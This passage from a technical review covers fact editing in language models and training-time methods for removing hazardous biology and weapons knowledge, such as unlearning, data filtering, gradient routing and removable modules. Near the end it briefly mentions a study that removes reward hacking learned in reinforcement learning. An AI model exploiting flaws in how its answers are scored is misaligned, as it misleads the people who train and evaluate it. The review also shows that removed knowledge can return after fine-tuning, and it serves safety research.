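At 5,000 edits, all four models performed at chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit may run out of free directions, but this would not explain why GPT-J recovered. They leave open whether the recovery is real or results from a fault in the evaluation. GPT-J's general language abilities declined only gradually over the same edits, which makes a fault in the 5,000-edit result more plausible.

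The damage to Llama 3 8B is clearer because it appears on several other tests. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. Editing thousands of facts can therefore damage a model's refusal behavior, even though none of the edits concern safety.

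How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 99.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and AlphaEdit's calculation does not account for this. Efficacy was also near chance in Phi-3, but the unedited model gave Paris and Berlin almost equal probabilities on a test prompt, so the set-up may be at fault.

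### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

Locate-then-edit methods assume that a fact is easiest to change where tracing finds it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and expressed the effect as a share of the damage repaired:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

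For many facts, the effect was largest outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their edits. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and calculated how much of the possible increase in its probability the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

The rewrite score divides the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest rise possible, so an edit that raises that probability from 10 to 91 per cent scores 0.81/0.90, or 0.9. Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, since facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were not generally easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance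 in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME may have left tracing little to explain. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are more informative because success varied more within each layer. They tried five kinds of edit, illustrated here with the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

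- *Error injection* makes the model answer "Sweden".
- *Tracing reversal* makes it give the answer it would give if noise corrupted the university's name.
- *Fact erasure* lowers the probability of "Spain".
- *Fact amplification* raises the probability of "Spain".
- *Fact forcing* makes the model answer "Spain" even when noise corrupts the name.

The edits used ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing effects and edit success was strongest for fact forcing by fine-tuning, which has the same noisy input and goal as causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer for each fact from its tracing result.

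The finding also held with other measures of success, a second data set, GPT-2 XL, and a different localization method. The tests covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, but within those limits they are strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

Meng and colleagues had found that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL worked best close to the average tracing peak, at the subject's last token in the middle layers. This finding and that of Hase and colleagues can both be true because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing can help identify a token and range of layers that generally work well for editing, without identifying the best layer for a particular fact, such as one about the Space Needle or Madrid's university.

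### What a successful edit shows about storage

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 12 add 10 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layer 12 never stored the old fact and layers 5 to 7 still do.

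An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. In GPT-2 XL, the logit lens first showed a sign of Elon Musk's South African birthplace at layer 39, with the word "Cape". After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24, so the edited fact emerged differently from the original. This is a single case, and ROME optimizes its vector to promote the new answer as strongly as possible, which could make the answer appear early regardless of where the old fact is stored.

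If edits to many layers can change the same answer, a successful edit at one layer does not show that the old fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts, but the edits add little evidence about where facts are stored. Their tracing experiments still support a role for those layers. Hase and colleagues also point out a problem with the override explanation. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it is surprising that the choice of layer for a new fact matters so little.

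An edit can succeed perfectly on the usual tests without showing that the changed weights stored the fact. ROME's single edits come fairly close to editable localization for the prompt and its paraphrases, but they fall well short for the fact as a whole, because the fact's consequences often stay the same and other facts about the subject often change.

### Edits across languages and training stages

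The best layers to edit also vary between BERT-style encoder models, which read the whole text at once, and decoder models such as BLOOM, which predict it from left to right. In *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, Beniwal, Nandagopan and Singh (2024) changed whether models judged a statement true, then repeated the statement in six languages. They used MEND, which trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. The table shows how often the change carried over to a reworded or translated statement in models fine-tuned on English data.

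| Layers edited | Multilingual BERT (encoder) | BLOOM-560M (decoder) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| Middle | 77.9% | 70.0% |
| Last | 78.7% | 59.2% |

Beniwal and colleagues conclude that the two types of model store facts in different places. Editing the middle layers clearly worked best in BLOOM, but in multilingual BERT, editing the last layers was less than one point better than editing the middle ones. The best place to edit a fact may also differ from where it is stored, as Hase and colleagues showed.

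The best layers to edit in BLOOM varied with its earlier fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on English, English edits worked best in the middle layers. After fine-tuning on Hindi, Hindi edits worked better in the first layers (92.4 per cent) than in the middle ones (85.6 per cent). A layer that works well in a base model may not be the best one to edit after further training. But the comparison changes the language of the edits as well as the fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone may not explain the difference. Beniwal and colleagues also made every edit after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether an existing edit would survive it.

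The other evidence on whether edits survive is also indirect, and it is mixed. Du and colleagues found that post-trained models can usually use a base model's activations for facts, which suggests that a vector written by an edit could still work after post-training. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, weight changes from one copy of a model remained useful in another copy with different training. But fine-tuning on new facts can damage old ones, and a long series of edits can undo earlier edits. An edited fact may be especially vulnerable if it depends on a change to one layer while the old association remains elsewhere.

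Survival and transfer also need separate tests. To test survival, researchers would edit a base model, post-train it, and compare the edit's efficacy, locality and ripple effects before and after post-training. To test transfer, they would calculate the weight change in the base model and add it to a model that has already been post-trained. An edit could transfer successfully but not survive, because post-training might overwrite it.

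## Choosing during training where hazardous knowledge is stored

A developer who controls training can choose in advance which weights will store hazardous knowledge, instead of having to find them in a finished model, as fact editing does. For example, the developer can let text about virology update only a reserved set of neurons, then delete those neurons when training ends. The deletion is meant to remove the knowledge, which would remain in a model that was only trained to refuse.

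### Unlearning after training

The more common approach is unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Gradient ascent makes unwanted text less probable. Rejection tuning teaches the model to answer questions about a topic with "I don't know". Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations instead. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, give its objective as

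$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{hazardous text}} \lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{general text}} \lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $h_0$ is the same activation before unlearning, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards the random direction, and the second keeps activations on general text as they were.

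A model can stop giving an answer while the information remains in its weights. For example, training can suppress "1947" as Stephen King's birth year by changing only the later layers that turn this information into a word, while the early layers still retrieve it.

Suppressing knowledge in one format may not suppress it in others. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested this on facts about famous people. Rejection tuning cut the probability of the right answer by 58 per cent on direct questions, 34 per cent on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5 per cent on multiple choice. Gradient ascent, which trains on running text, cut it by 49 per cent on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20 per cent on multiple choice. A broader benchmark on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed the same problem.

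Ye and colleagues offer a different explanation for each method. Rejection tuning links the refusal to the format of a direct question. Gradient ascent makes the token "1947" less likely, but the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter such as "A", which the training never suppressed. Models may also use different components for different formats, but these failures could occur even if all formats drew on one stored fact.

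### Restricting unlearning to located layers

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether unlearning works better when it changes only the layers that look up a fact. They trained Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They located the lookup layers by training probes to predict an athlete's sport and choosing the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For comparison, they fine-tuned the components that causal tracing ranked highest.

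They then retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. More was recovered after the edits guided by causal tracing because they left the original sport in the early layers, where probes could still read it with almost 100 per cent accuracy.

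This fits with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. It also suggests that a different way of locating facts can help. The evidence is narrow because the task covered only three sports and was the only one for which the retraining test was informative. In the other tasks, the models relearned the facts either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the researchers had edited.

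### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove hazardous text before training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed documents that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, was 30.8 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent for a model trained on unfiltered text. Performance on harmless tasks did not drop significantly. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. But that advantage was already small, so the result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect more capable models.

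Filtering also depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Loosening the filter to keep more useful biology would also let more hazardous text through.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed keeping all the text but controlling which weights learn from it. They use three steps:

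1. *Expand:* add new neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. *Route:* train the model on all the text, but block or reduce updates to the original neurons in those layers on selected tokens of the unwanted text. All neurons still take part in the forward pass, which produces the prediction.
3. *Ablate:* delete the new neurons, then train briefly on general text to repair the damage.

Researchers first tried to make a 28-million-parameter model forget children's stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. When all of them were labeled, filtering was best at keeping the knowledge from returning after retraining on 64 of the stories. Routing also harmed performance on other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed.

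Cloud and colleagues use *absorption* to explain why routing has an advantage when labels are incomplete. The reserved neurons learn useful features from the labelled text. They are also active on similar unlabelled text, where they reduce the prediction error, so the other neurons have less to learn. In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream, and that entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

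The largest language model they tested had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting the neurons, they repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then retrained it for 20 steps on two biology examples from the WMDP training text. The table shows the model's loss, and the last column gives the lowest loss during retraining.

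| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology text | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Same, leaving out the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone damaged predictions of general text even more than predictions of biology text. The damage was greater on biology text only after the repair, when perplexity was about 20 per cent above its original level on biology text and 3 per cent above it on general text. The loss on biology text stayed higher even when the 20 tokens were excluded, so the damage wasn't limited to a few words. But the repair used general text, which could explain part of the gap. Loss also doesn't measure how many dangerous questions the model could still answer.

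### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the method into selective gradient masking. They reserve one attention head and a few MLP neurons in every layer and sort the training text into three groups.

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Normal | Gradients for all other weights set to zero | Reserved |
| Labelled as general | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | All others |
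| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |

Training on some general text without the reserved weights prepares the model for losing them. When training ends, the developer permanently sets these weights to zero.

The method also masks different gradients. Suppose a general neuron reads $x$ with the vector $k$, has the activation $a = f(x \cdot k)$, and writes the vector $v$. If $e$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, training calculates three quantities for this neuron:

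$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial v} = a\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial k} = (e \cdot v)\,f'(x \cdot k)\,x, \qquad \text{signal to earlier layers} = (e \cdot v)\,f'(x \cdot k)\,k$$

The original method masks the gradient of the activation, $e \cdot v$. This freezes $k$ but not $v$, so unwanted text can still change what the general neuron writes. It also stops the gradient from passing through the neuron to earlier layers, which distorts the updates to their weights. Selective gradient masking instead calculates all gradients normally, then sets only those of $k$ and $v$ to zero. Both vectors stay fixed, and the earlier layers still receive the full gradient.

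This made a large difference when Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. With the original method, the final losses were about the same as those of a model only 20 per cent of the way through training on filtered text.

### Comparison with filtering

In the Wikipedia experiment, the weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Shilov and colleagues expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty relative to ordinary training. A penalty of 38 per cent means an ordinarily trained model would reach the same loss with 38 per cent less compute.

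| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most knowledge of biology and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but it slightly reduced general knowledge. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the researchers replaced the removed articles with more general text.

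They then measured how much further training on biology text each model needed to match the ordinary model's biology loss. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models 92 million each. The original data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the masked model had to relearn much of the subject. Its weaker general knowledge may have slowed it slightly. In the later stages, it relearned at the same rate as a weakly filtered model with equally weak general knowledge.

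In principle, masking also gives the developer a second model for trusted users, one that keeps its knowledge of biology. But with the settings in the table, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85 per cent. Looser masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30 per cent, and the penalty after deletion was still 88 per cent.

### Unwanted text without a label

To test how well masking tolerates labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. When 20 per cent of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. With filtering,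 by definition, a model learns from all the unwanted text that the filter misses.

Spanish is easy to tell from English, and the missing labels were chosen at random. A real classifier would probably miss hazardous text that resembles ordinary science, and absorption might then work less well. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic because its labels came from an actual classifier and some articles outside the biology category also contain biology.

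### Removable modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP layer for each subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

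Removing a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and was similarly robust to fine-tuning. By contrast, fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of MaxEnt, an unlearning method. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM's loss on removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering.

A simpler method is to train a model on filtered text, then add a small set of weights for each subject. It did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were available. GRAM's advantages were that it tolerated missing labels and could combine several modules without losing performance.

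All these methods require training from scratch. The method of Jin and colleagues, REX, moves knowledge within a finished mixture-of-experts model:

1. In each layer, it copies the eight experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals.
2. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts and cannot use the copies. The model also learns to send hazardous text to the copies.
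3. It deletes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining experts.

The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without life-science material.

| Model | Original | REX, before → after | RMU alone, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
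| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

Putting the deleted experts back into Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent, which is strong evidence that they carry information the model needs for these questions. In Intern-S2, however, RMU caused most of the drop in accuracy. Deletion lowered it from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6. This may be why Intern-S2 regained so much in fine-tuning.

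The fine-tuning comparison also favours REX because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with the removable experts attached, so these experts could absorb hazardous knowledge before the final deletion. The figures therefore measure how well the removal survives the developer's own post-training. Someone who fine-tuned the public model would not have those experts and might recover more hazardous knowledge.

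### Knowledge that is hard to separate

Much hazardous knowledge is also useful. Virology helps people develop vaccines as well as weapons, so a model that loses hazardous knowledge may also lose some useful knowledge. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, general knowledge scores fell most in biology and health. These subjects made up 15 per cent of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the decrease.

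A model might also rebuild a missing capability from facts it still has. Cloud and colleagues warn that general biology could teach a model enough to help with a weapon even if its training data contained no text about weapons. Models can usually combine separately learned facts by reasoning step by step, so removing one fact may offer little protection if a model can infer it from others. A user can also put the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

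### Evidence at larger scales

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between removed and retained subjects, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, widened as the models got larger. But they point out that in absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. They did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes.

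Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used gradient routing in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They aimed to remove reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) rather than hazardous knowledge.

No one has shown that these methods work in a frontier model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The GRAM experiments also measured how well models predict text, which is only a proxy for what they can help someone do. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether post-training would preserve or erode the separation between modules.
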